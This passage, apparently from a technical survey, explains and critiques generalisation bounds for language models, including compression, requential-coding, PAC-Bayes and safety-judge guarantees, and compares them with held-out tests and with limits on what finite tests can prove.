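Suppose a model's expected loss on the next token, given the text so far, is 3 bits, and its actual loss is 5 bits. The difference of 2 bits is the surprise. Before the token appears, the expected surprise is zero whatever the earlier text was, so the running total of surprises is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. Azuma's inequality limits martingales much as Hoeffding's inequality limits sums of independent quantities. The bound therefore keeps its form, but $m$ is now the number of tokens.

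For the model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each, 1.2 trillion tokens reduce the square root from 31 to about 0.09. With a loss range of 18 bits, the penalty is about 1.6 bits per token. With a penalty this small, the researchers no longer needed SubLoRA. They could apply post-training quantisation to a finished model, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. They computed bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models at 2 bits per weight, using Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. For the 7-billion-weight version, the bound on the loss was 4.28 bits, against 14.97 for guessing. A similar bound guaranteed that the model's top choice is the right token at least 52.5% of the time.

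These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models that people use. They also certify that the models capture more than simple word statistics. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict a token from the last few tokens by looking up counts. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for the smallest GPT-2 on the same text. Chains that used more earlier tokens did worse because they had to store so many counts, and the bound for one that used four was 22.4 bits.

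### What the token-level theorem covers

Counting tokens changes the quantity that the theorem bounds. Write $x_{<i}$ for the text that came before token $i$ in the training data, which is the token's context, and $\ell_h$ for the model's loss. The bounded quantity is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_h(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \,\middle|\, x_{<i}\right],$$

where $X_i$ is a fresh draw of the token that follows that context. The contexts stay as they were in the data, and only the next token changes.

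Suppose a training document begins "The patient was given". The theorem covers the other words that might have come next, but not a new document about a different patient. After a few dozen words, almost every new document has a context that no training document shares, so the theorem leaves out most of the text a model processes in use. The document-level bound, however, covers the average loss on new documents from the same source.

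Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the restriction but argue that the quantity is still informative. Many different tokens can follow most contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model that had only stored the training text would predict new continuations badly. The restriction also matters little in some uses. Biologists who design antibodies, for example, often start from a known sequence, which can come from the training data, and use a model to suggest changes.

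To give evidence that the bounded quantity matters in practice, the researchers estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes. They drew fresh tokens from LLaMA2-7B because they could not sample from the true source of the text. The estimates had a correlation of 97.9% with the models' average accuracy on other tasks and 99.1% with their perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on other texts.

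This is weaker support than it looks. The comparison used a few sizes of one model, and larger versions of GPT-2 are better at nearly everything. Almost any quantity that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy, including the number of weights. The correlation also concerns the true loss that the theorem bounds, and not the bound itself. In each of three families of models from the paper, the bound gets worse as the model grows:

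| Models, by number of weights | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M, 355M, 774M) | 7.61 | 8.50 | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 4.28 | 4.51 | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| Antibody models (94M, 212M, 377M) | 1.62 | 2.06 | 2.41 | 4.86 |

All figures are in bits per token. Ranking the GPT-2 or LLaMA2 models by these bounds would put the most capable one last, because a model's description grows with its number of weights while the amount of text stays the same. Going from 7 to 70 billion weights multiplies the penalty by about 3.2 (the square root of ten), which outweighs the larger model's better predictions.

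### Compute-optimal models

Developers usually train larger models on more text. For a fixed amount of computing power, about 20 training tokens per weight works best, a ratio known as Chinchilla scaling after the DeepMind model that made it famous. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how the token-level bound changes as models and data grow in this ratio.

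Let $N$ be the number of weights, $b$ the bits per weight after quantisation and $D$ the number of training tokens. The complexity $C$ is the length of the model's description per training token, in natural-log units:

$$C \approx \frac{N\,b\ln 2}{D}.$$

At 20 tokens per weight, $C$ depends only on $b$, so a larger model has no larger penalty. Finzi and colleagues also made the penalty smaller. Azuma's inequality allows for the possibility that the loss swings across its full range at every token. They proved a version of Freedman's inequality, which takes account of how much the loss really varies, and theirs can be computed from the training data alone. It gives

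$$R \le \hat R + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantisation gap}.$$

Here $R$ is the loss of the smoothed and quantised model on fresh next tokens, and $\hat R$ is the original model's training loss. $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss, $\sqrt{2C}$ accounts for smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights. The large factor $\ln V$, the loss from guessing, now multiplies $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$, which makes that term smaller because $C$ is well below 1.

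In the worked example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each weight takes 3 bits, so $C$ is about 1/9. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in all (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The gap of 1.8 nats means that the guaranteed geometric mean probability of the right token is about a sixth of its value on the training data.

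The researchers tested the formula on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved copies from throughout training. They chose the copies trained on closest to 20 tokens per weight and quantised them to 4 bits. The bound improved steadily with model size, but they left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not quantise properly.

The paper's title overstates this result. The two largest terms, $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$, stay constant as models grow. The variation in the loss and the quantisation gap shrink, but together they contribute only a fraction of a nat. Much of the improvement in the total bound comes from the falling training loss, which can be measured without a theorem. For the bound on the generalisation gap to approach zero, $C$ has to fall, which requires the model's description to grow more slowly than the number of weights.

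Finzi and colleagues had indirect evidence that such descriptions exist. They estimated how much information a model takes from its data by adding up, over all training tokens, how much the model's loss on each token fell between first seeing it and the end of training. For Pythia, this total grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. But the estimate is not a proven upper limit, because no one can rebuild the model from it. It was also larger than the 4-bit description for every Pythia model, and the trend lines cross only at 20 to 30 billion weights.

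### Requential coding

In July 2026, a group that included two of the same researchers replaced this estimate with a real code. Their paper, *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), describes a model by its training history instead of its weights. Storing the whole training text would let anyone repeat the training, but it would take far too many bits, most of which would encode details that the model never learns. The method instead trains a teacher model on real text and a student, the model being described, only on text that the student has generated itself.

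The sender and the receiver of the code start with the same untrained student, the same training rule and the same seed for random numbers. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. The receiver has the same student and the same seed, so it can generate the same series.
2. The sender uses the teacher to select one candidate. The selection rule ensures that the chosen batch has the same distribution as text written by the teacher.
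3. The sender records only the number of the chosen candidate.
4. Both copies of the student train on the chosen batch, which keeps them identical for the next step.

The list of recorded numbers is a complete description of the final student. The receiver never needs the teacher or the real text.

If $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution over batches at step $t$ and $P_t$ the student's, recording the choice takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)$ bits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The total length is

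$$L \approx \sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t).$$

The exact bound adds a small overhead at each step, which is negligible for batches of 100,000 tokens or more.

To see where the saving comes from, suppose the teacher has learned that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, while the student still assigns heads a probability of 50%. Storing a series of tosses using the student's probabilities takes 1 bit per toss. Selecting a series with the right statistics from the student's own candidates takes 0.19 bits per toss, because the code leaves out the 0.81 bits per toss that are pure chance. Once the student also assigns heads a probability of 75%, selecting a series takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the tosses remain.

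In experiments on text and images, encoding the model took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than storing the training data. A language model trained on 20 tokens per weight could be encoded in about 1 bit per weight. For a vocabulary of 50,000, reducing the code from 4 bits per weight to 1 shrinks the generalisation gap in Finzi and colleagues' formula from roughly 2.1 nats to 0.7.

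Qiu and colleagues compared their bounds with quantisation bounds that assume each weight can be stored in 4 bits without any loss of accuracy, which no real method achieves. Their bound was still better for models trained at 20 tokens per weight, the largest of which had about a billion weights. When they kept the data fixed at 2 billion tokens and enlarged the model, their bound improved while the quantisation bound got worse. That improvement reverses the pattern in the GPT-2 and LLaMA2 bounds. Larger models also needed shorter codes in total to reach a given loss, because they learn more from each token.

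The number of bits per weight also fell with model size, following a power law fitted to the five largest models. If that trend continues, $C$ and the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero. This prediction is an extrapolation from the tested models, whose bounds are proven.

The theorem applies to the student, not to the teacher or to an ordinary model trained on real text. The researchers did not write out the codes, because finding a suitable candidate would require the sender to search through a number of batches that grows exponentially with the divergence, which is infeasible for large batches. They instead drew text directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution of training text, and added up the divergences. They proved that a code with a length close to this sum exists with high probability, and the compression bound requires only that a short description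 exists.

The bound is still token-level, with the same fixed contexts as before, and it concerns the average loss over ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of what a model writes may matter more than its loss on text written by people, and that moving from single tokens to whole sequences needs further work. A single wrong token can make a 200-token answer wrong while hardly affecting the average loss.

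### Repeated data

Developers who run short of text may train on the same text in several passes, called epochs. A quantised model takes up the same number of bits after one epoch as after ten, so a bound based on quantisation cannot reflect the extra memorisation. The requential code, by contrast, gets longer with every step in which teacher and student differ.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model for multiple epochs on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the penalty soon rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound was lowest after about one epoch. They interpret this as a prediction of gradual overfitting.

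The direction of the prediction is sensible, but its timing is less reliable. The code can only grow, because it still includes information that the model later forgets, while $D$ stays at 100 million. The bound must therefore rise once the training loss stops falling fast enough. Because the bound can rise while the true loss is still falling, developers still need held-out text to decide when to stop training.

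### A certificate based on sparse features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, try to bound generalisation without describing the whole model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They argue that a model generalises because it uses a limited pool of features, and their bound includes a penalty based on the size of that pool.

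For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.86 bits per token on sequences of 32 tokens, just below the 15.62 bits for guessing. The pool contained 24,390 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary, so sparsity could hardly improve the bound. The penalty of about 7 bits comes mainly from a loose formula for the number of possible pools. There are relatively few ways to leave out 186 features, and an exact count would reduce the penalty to about 1.5 bits. The penalty's name is misleading, because a pool containing every feature would have no penalty, as only one such pool is possible.

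The guarantee depends on the test data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fix both networks before measuring the loss on 70,000 separate sequences, which they assume are independent. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly and, with an allowance of about 0.07 bits, would give an upper bound on the loss of less than 8 bits. They concede that this simpler bound is tighter but defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalises.

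They also assume that new text seldom activates features outside the pool. When they identified GPT-2's pool from only 1,000 sequences, this assumption failed for about a third of new sequences and the bound rose to 20.11, which is vacuous. Google's Gemma-2B did better in the same test, which they take as a sign that larger models have more compact internal structure. But part of Gemma's advantage comes from its smaller dictionary of 16,384 features, and the people who trained the autoencoder chose that size.

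### A certificate for quantised models

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, September 2026) proposes describing a model by its behaviour instead of its stored weights. Rounding often makes different sets of weights behave identically. Suppose a prior gives equal probability to three versions of a model, and two of them have the same loss on every input. Specifying one version takes $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, but specifying the behaviour that two of them share takes only 0.58 bits. The proof is the same as for the compression bound, with the prior probabilities of equivalent versions added together.

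Adding up equivalent versions of a model is sound, but it improved the bounds for complete models only slightly. For character-level models with 11,072 weights, tested on the works of Shakespeare, compression alone gave bounds of 5.07 to 5.43 bits per character, compared with 6.02 for guessing. Adding up equivalent versions lowered the bounds to between 5.04 and 5.36.

These results depend on the choice of population, which is the 1,115,362 positions in one fixed text. The researchers draw positions at random, so the examples are independent, but the guarantee covers only that text. A model this small could also be run on every position to get its exact loss. Because the researchers fixed the models before drawing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a bound of about 3.4 bits for the best one.

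The useful bounds for GPT-2 are local, covering a set of alternatives that differ from a reference model by a single weight in one layer. Shared behaviour among these alternatives reduced the number of bits needed by about 15, while the two weight matrices in that part of the network take at least 4.7 million bits. The bound was vacuous when it included all the bits for both matrices.

The method is more informative about whether small changes to a model are safe. In OLMoE, an open model with about 7 billion weights, Eamaz and Soltanalian identified 27,550 weights in the output layer whose signs could apparently be flipped in any combination without changing the model's predictions. They checked this on 8,192 fresh pieces of text and found four on which some combination might change a prediction. From this they derived an upper limit of 0.217% on the rate of such failures in new text from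 the same source. The limit does not measure whether the original predictions are right, and it is calculated from the results on the fresh text, as in any held-out test.

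## Bounds on task accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with a held-out test

A bound on next-token loss does not show how often a model will solve a maths problem or write a working program. Developers often improve such skills by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gave the first useful bounds on the accuracy of billion-parameter models trained this way.

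### Moving the randomness outside the model

As with SubLoRA, only the changes to the starting weights need to be described. Here, the starting weights are the base model's. Zhu and colleagues apply the compression bound to these changes, which together are called the update, and treat each problem as one example.

A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. This is a difficulty for the compression bound, which compares all candidate models on the same fixed data, because each candidate produces its own random answers. Zhu and colleagues address this with the Gumbel-max trick. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and normally converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token from them. The trick instead adds an independent random number to each score, drawn from a fixed probability distribution called the Gumbel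 distribution, and takes the token with the highest total. Each token is then chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. For example, if there are only two tokens and one scores $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) higher, it is chosen 75% of the time, as in ordinary sampling.

The random numbers do not depend on the model, so one can imagine drawing them all in advance and treating each problem's list as part of the data. Given a problem and its list, each candidate update produces one definite answer, which is right or wrong, so the union bound works as before.

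Let $A(h)$ be the accuracy of the model with update $h$ on new problems, and $\hat A(h)$ the share of right answers when it answers each of $m$ training problems $n$ times. If the update takes $C$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every update satisfies

$$A(h) \ge \hat A(h) - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The 1 in the first bracket allows for luck in which problems the training set contains, and the $1/\sqrt n$ allows for luck in the sampled answers. Only the $1/\sqrt n$ shrinks when the model answers each problem more often, and with 64 answers per problem it is an eighth of the first term. To save computing time, Zhu and colleagues measured $\hat A$ on a random sample of 4,096 training problems, which adds an allowance of 2.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

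### A student small enough to certify

The bound does not depend on how training found the update, so training can use a large update along the way as long as the final one is short. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and first trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA. They then trained a student by distillation, in which the student wrote answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities at every token. The student used TinyLoRA, which, like SubLoRA, generates all the weight changes from a short list of numbers, here 3,984. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values. The finished updates take up less than a kilobyte.

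| Domain | Training problems | Update (bits) | Bound below measured accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The last column follows from the formula and the code lengths. It matches the paper's statement that the bounds lie within 6–11% of the student's accuracy, so those figures are percentage points. The bounds exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51 points. The 51-point gap is on database queries, where the base model scored only about 5%. Part of that gain may be in formatting, since an answer outside the required tags counted as a failure.

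The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, so if a teacher solved 70% of problems, a student at the bottom of that range would solve about 59%. The teacher's update took on average 14,796 times as many bits as the student's. The guarantee covers only the compressed student. Ordinary LoRA updates to the same base model gave vacuous bounds, and training TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bounds by 15 points on average.

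### Guarantees for AI judges

Many developers use language models to judge whether another model's response is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026), Lamb, Torr and Rudner bound the error rate of such judges. They fine-tuned five existing safety classifiers, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four sets of labelled prompts and responses.

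Their most compact method, LoRA-GT, learns one to four numbers per layer. Earlier methods also stored a scale for each layer to convert the rounded numbers back. LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole model, which reduces the smallest update for an 8-billion-weight judge from 576 bits to 80, excluding a small overhead. The table gives the range across the five judges at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Error on test data | Upper bound on error |
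|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

On BeaverTails, every bound is within two points of the measured error. On Egida, the bounds are much looser, although a non-vacuous bound from 792 examples is unusual for a language model. Ordinary LoRA had lower error rates, 9–11% on Egida and 14–15% on BeaverTails, but its updates were so long that all its bounds were vacuous.

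The guarantee applies to prompts and responses from the same source as the labelled data. If a developer changes the monitored model or its system prompt, someone has to collect new data and recompute the bound. The bound also limits only the overall error rate, which combines harmful responses that the judge lets through with harmless ones that it blocks. A judge with an error rate of 17% could miss most harmful responses if they are rare.

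Lamb and colleagues note that the base model must be independent of the data used for the bound. This is hard to verify for either paper, because much of the data was public before developers trained the base models. A held-out test made from the same data would have the same problem.

### Certifying a model through a simpler one

A developer would usually rather deploy the accurate original than its compressed student. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, February 2026) transfers a guarantee from a simple model, the surrogate, to a complex one, the target. If the target gets an input wrong, either the surrogate also gets it wrong or the two disagree. The target's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. The surrogate's error rate can be bounded using training data. Measuring disagreement needs only fresh, unlabelled inputs,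 and an ordinary held-out bound then limits its true rate.

Bazinet and colleagues tested this on image classifiers at 99% confidence. Using a compressed surrogate, they bounded the target's error at 3.45% for handwritten digits, where its measured test error was 0.50%, and at 35.06% for CIFAR-10, where it was 5.84%. The CIFAR-10 surrogate's own error bound was 20.15%, and disagreement between the surrogate and the target added the rest.

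The best results, 1.79% and 17.36%, came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the training data and tested on the remainder. This is a held-out test of the surrogate, so the best version of the method does not rely on a training-data bound. The researchers had also set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. If they had used the labels of those images, an ordinary held-out test of the target would have given a bound of about 6.4%.

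The method is most useful when labels are expensive and unlabelled inputs are plentiful. It can also bound the accuracy lost when a model is changed, even if neither version has a useful bound of its own. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues showed that rounding the weights to 4 bits could raise the error rate by at most about two percentage points. They left text generation to future work.

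### The case for simply holding out a test

A held-out test of 1,000 items has an allowance of about 3.9 points at 95% confidence, and it applies to the original model without compression or a student. Zhu and colleagues' four bounds all have larger allowances, even though they use hundreds of thousands of problems. By Hoeffding's inequality, a held-out test would need 127 problems to match their allowance for mathematics and 423 to match the one for database queries. They measured the student's accuracy on 4,096 problems, which would have given an allowance of 1.9 points as a held-out test.

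Zhu and colleagues also tested each student on the three domains it had not been trained on. They had chosen the student without using problems from those domains, so the description length drops out of the formula, leaving essentially a held-out bound. With 4,096 problems, the allowance is about 2.4 points. A maths-trained student therefore has a tighter guarantee on general-knowledge questions than on mathematics.

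All twelve of these bounds were better than guessing, and nine exceeded the base model's accuracy. The bound on general knowledge for the student trained on mathematics was 25.9 points above the base model's score, while the bound on mathematics for the student trained on database queries was 4.0 points below the base model's score on that subject. These bounds require labelled problems from the new domain, so they do not predict performance in a domain that nobody has tested.

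Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, found the same pattern when they re-examined 14 published PAC-Bayes guarantees for neural networks. In 13 of them, a held-out bound was tighter. Those guarantees relied on a good prior built from part of the data, and the final model hardly moved away from it. Training could have stopped once the prior was built, and the rest of the data could have been used as a test.

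### What the bounds offer in return

Defenders of training-data bounds point out that a held-out test uses up labelled data, typically 10–35% of it according to Picard-Weibel and colleagues. This matters most when labels are scarce. In Lamb and colleagues' comparison, the PAC-Bayes bound was up to 27 points tighter on Egida when the held-out set was very small. But the held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10% of the data on the two smallest datasets, or 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three points.

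Ten per cent of Egida is only 79 examples. If an ordinary LoRA judge got eight of those wrong, the held-out bound on its error would be about 20%, compared with 36% for the best compressed judge. The compressed judges were also less accurate on BeaverTails, where their test error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of ordinary LoRA judges.

Zhu and colleagues used 12,800 problems in each of their two training stages (200 steps of 64 problems). Even their smallest dataset had more than 400,000 problems left over, enough to test the more accurate teacher without giving up any training data.

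A stronger argument for a training-data bound is that it holds for every candidate at once. A developer can therefore keep adjusting the model in response to the data, which would invalidate a held-out test. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes this simultaneous guarantee as the appeal of PAC-Bayes, but says the best such bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from a test split.

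For finished models, though, the held-out test works well even when it is used to choose among them. Picking the best of a million models on 1,000 items raises the allowance only from 3.9 points to 9.2, which is still less than Zhu and colleagues' allowance for mathematics. Choosing by the bound did not produce better judges either. When Lamb and colleagues selected one of nine versions of a judge for each dataset, the average test error was 21.7% using the bound and 20.9% using a validation set.

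The third claim is that these bounds help explain why a model generalises. A held-out test gives a 1,000-bit update and a million-bit update the same guarantee if they make the same number of mistakes, whereas Lamb and colleagues' bounds were tighter for shorter updates in 39 of 40 comparisons. This is weak evidence for the claim, because the formula includes the update's length and would produce the same pattern even if length had nothing to do with generalisation. In fact, the judges with the longest updates had the lowest test error.

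Picard-Weibel and colleagues make a more general objection. They proved that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes probability across levels of training error. For example, a standard bound can guarantee an error of 1.5% on handwritten digits, using 60,000 examples, only if the prior assigns a probability of more than about five in a trillion to classifiers with a training error below 1.65%. Random guessing would do that well with probability below $10^{-50{,}000}$. The prior must therefore favour good classifiers before any data are used, and the theorem does not explain why it would. When a compression bound is tight, they attribute this to the idea that good models are compressible, rather than to PAC-Bayes.

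An update of 7,726 bits is too small to store the answers to 456,285 maths problems, so most of the student's improvement on them must come from something more general than memorised answers. A test score cannot establish this. The student may have learned a method, or just learned to use abilities that the base model already had. The bound takes the base model's 4 billion weights as given, so it does not explain how the base model acquired those abilities.

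## What a finite test can prove about tasks it left out

People often claim more for a model than good performance on new items from one source, such as that it can add, or that it answers well at every hospital that uses it. Wu and colleagues studied when a finite test can justify such claims. A relatively small test can justify a claim about average performance in known settings that overlap. Testing alone generally cannot justify a claim that the model is right on every input.

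### Tasks, capabilities and protocols

The smallest unit in the theory is an item, such as a question with its correct answer. A task $t$ is a pair $(Q_t, \phi_t)$, where $Q_t$ is a distribution over items and $\phi_t$ is a judge, a rule that turns the model's output on an item into a result such as "right" or "wrong". If the result is a number, the task risk $\mu_t(f)$ of a model $f$ is the average result over items drawn from $Q_t$ and over the model's randomness.

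Tasks can be broad or narrow. Answering patients' questions at one hospital is a task with a wide distribution of items. Wu and colleagues treat adding each pair of numbers as a separate task with a single item.

For a task family $\mathcal{T}$, a capability is any summary of a model that depends only on how its results are distributed on the tasks in $\mathcal{T}$. Examples are the risk profile, which lists $\mu_t(f)$ for every task, and the worst-case risk, which is the largest value in that list. Two models with the same distribution of results on every task therefore have the same capability, even if they work differently inside.

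An evaluation protocol consists of a rule for choosing items and a rule for turning the results into an estimate. It may choose each item based on earlier results, and it may use items from outside the task family. Given a margin $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the protocol succeeds if, for every model under consideration, its estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true capability with probability at least $1-\delta$. Wu and colleagues assume that the tester knows the whole task family, including each distribution, though most testers know less.

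### Average performance in many settings

Suppose a company's medical assistant serves 100 hospitals, and the company wants to measure the assistant's accuracy at each one to within five percentage points. Each hospital is an environment, meaning a distribution over questions and their right answers.

The obvious method is for the company to run a separate test for each of the 100 hospitals, dividing a 5% failure probability among them and allowing for errors in both directions. By Hoeffding's inequality, each test then needs $\ln(4{,}000)/(2 \times 0.05^2)$, or 1,659 questions, for a total of 165,900.

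If nothing connects the environments, no protocol can do much better. Wu and colleagues proved that some families of $m$ environments require on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ items. In their example, each environment consists of a different single item, and the model's answer to each item is like the toss of a slightly biased coin, with the direction of each bias independent of the others. Finding the direction of one bias takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, which give no information about the other coins. The same bound applies if the tester wants only the worst-case risk, because any environment might be the worst.

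Patients at different hospitals, however, ask many of the same questions. A method called importance weighting takes advantage of this overlap. The tester draws $n$ items $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from one shared pool with distribution $q$ and uses every result for every environment. In the estimate for environment $i$, which has distribution $p_i$, the loss $\ell(z_j)$ on each item gets the weight $p_i(z_j)/q(z_j)$:

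$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(z_j)}{q(z_j)}\,\ell(z_j).$$

For example, if heart questions make up 10% of the pool but 30% of the questions at one hospital, a mistake on one counts as three mistakes in that hospital's estimate. At a hospital where they make up 5%, it counts as half a mistake. On average, the weights exactly correct for the difference between the pool and the hospital.

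Large weights make the estimate unreliable, because a few items then decide the result. The $\chi^2$ divergence (chi-squared divergence) measures how uneven the weights are:

$$\chi^2(p_i\|q) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

It is zero when the environment and the pool have the same distribution. For a family $\mathcal{P}$ of environments, the $\chi^2$-radius is the divergence of the worst-covered environment when the tester has chosen the best possible pool:

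$$V(\mathcal{P}) = \inf_q \max_i \chi^2(p_i\|q).$$

Wu and colleagues proved that a shared test can estimate the risk in all $m$ environments with a number of items of order

$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $1+V$ appears because the variance of a weighted loss is at most the average of $(p_i/q)^2$ over the pool, which equals $1+\chi^2(p_i\|q)$. A single item with a huge weight could still distort a plain average, so the protocol divides the items into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages.

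Suppose that no hospital gives any question more than three times its weight in the pool. The average of $(p_i/q)^2$ over the pool equals the average of $p_i/q$ over the hospital's own questions, so it is at most 3, and $V$ is at most 2. The number of questions the shared test needs is then proportional to 3 instead of 100, apart from constant factors. We can get actual numbers by using Hoeffding's inequality again. The weighted losses lie between 0 and 3 instead of between 0 and 1, which multiplies the required number of questions by nine. A shared test therefore needs 14,930 questions instead of 165,900. If a million hospitals met the same condition, about 31,500 questions would be enough.

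The bound depends on the number of environments only through its logarithm, but that dependence cannot be removed. Wu and colleagues constructed families with $V$ at most 1 that still require on the order of $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ items. If the environments have no items in common, $V$ is $m-1$ and a shared pool does not reduce the number of items needed.

They also proved that the testing required must grow in proportion to $V$, but only for protocols whose pool does not underrepresent rare items too badly. Without that condition, $V$ can exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose a group of questions makes up 0.1% of one hospital's questions but only a billionth of the pool. The divergence is then about 1,000, yet a tester who ignored these questions would misjudge the hospital's error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. It is an open question whether a better measure would give matching upper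 and lower limits in every case.

The method extends to some infinite families. If the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of items differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, a model's risks under them also differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. A tester can therefore estimate the risk in a finite selection of environments and use the estimate from the nearest one for each of the rest. For example, suppose each item is a string of $k$ bits, each bit is 1 with the same probability, and the family contains an environment for every value of that probability. One test covers the whole family, and its size grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{k}$.

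In practice, the main difficulty is finding the weights. The company may know what share of each hospital's questions concern the heart, but is unlikely to know how probable any particular question is. Weights based on topics are correct only if heart questions are about as hard for the model at one hospital as at another. If a hospital's patients ask about something the pool doesn't cover, no weighting can make up for the missing results.

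### Being right on every input

When people say that a calculator can add, they mean that it gets every sum right. No finite test can establish this if we assume nothing about the model being tested, because another model might give the same answers on the tested sums and wrong answers on others. Wu and colleagues proved that limiting the model's size does not help in general, even though a small model has no room for an arbitrary list of exceptions.

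Their proof uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit $f$ takes $n$ bits as input and returns one bit, which they interpret as 1 if the model fails on that input and 0 if it succeeds. Let $C(f)$ be the number of failures among all $2^n$ inputs, and consider all circuits of at most $s$ gates, where $s$ is at least some constant times $n$. Suppose a tester can make $T$ queries and wants to estimate $C(f)$ to within $M$. If $n$ is large enough and

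$$T\,(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2},$$

no protocol can achieve this with probability at least 2/3 for every such circuit, even if it chooses its queries adaptively.

To see why, imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide which of two circuits to give the tester. One never fails. The other fails on $2M+1$ consecutive inputs, read as binary numbers, starting at a random place. The chance that any of the $T$ queries lands in this run is at most $T(2M+1)/2^n \le 1/4$. So at least three times in four, the tester sees no failure whichever circuit it is. No estimate can be within $M$ of both failure counts, 0 and $2M+1$, so the tester is then wrong at least half the time, and the overall chance of error is at least 3/8. The faulty circuit is small because it only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers.

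There are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ ways to pair two 32-bit numbers for addition. After a billion correct answers, a tester still cannot reliably tell an adder that is never wrong from one that is wrong on 4.6 billion of those pairs.

This does not contradict the bounds on average accuracy, since 4.6 billion errors amount to only one sum in four billion. A person who adds random numbers will almost certainly never encounter one. The errors matter if somebody can search for them, or if they affect the sums that a particular user needs.

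The theorem applies to black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the model's answers. An engineer who could inspect the faulty circuit might well find the range check. The theorem also doesn't show how often training produces models with hidden runs of errors. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks but have not proved any.

Some restrictions on the model make certification possible. For example, suppose the tester knows that the model computes some parity function. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a model that computes the wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering 20 random inputs correctly. With similar restrictions, tests on short inputs can sometimes show whether a model is correct on long inputs too.

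### When the new setting is unknown

Importance weighting requires the tester to know what each environment contains. But a model often moves to a setting nobody has described, and the tester has only some unlabelled inputs from it. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the classic bound for this case. One of its examples is a spam filter that a company trains on its current users' email and then gives to a new user.

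Let $R_S(h)$ be the error rate of a classifier $h$ in the source setting, where labels are available, and $R_T(h)$ its error rate in the new setting. Suppose the class of possible classifiers has VC dimension $d$ and the tester has $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each setting. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

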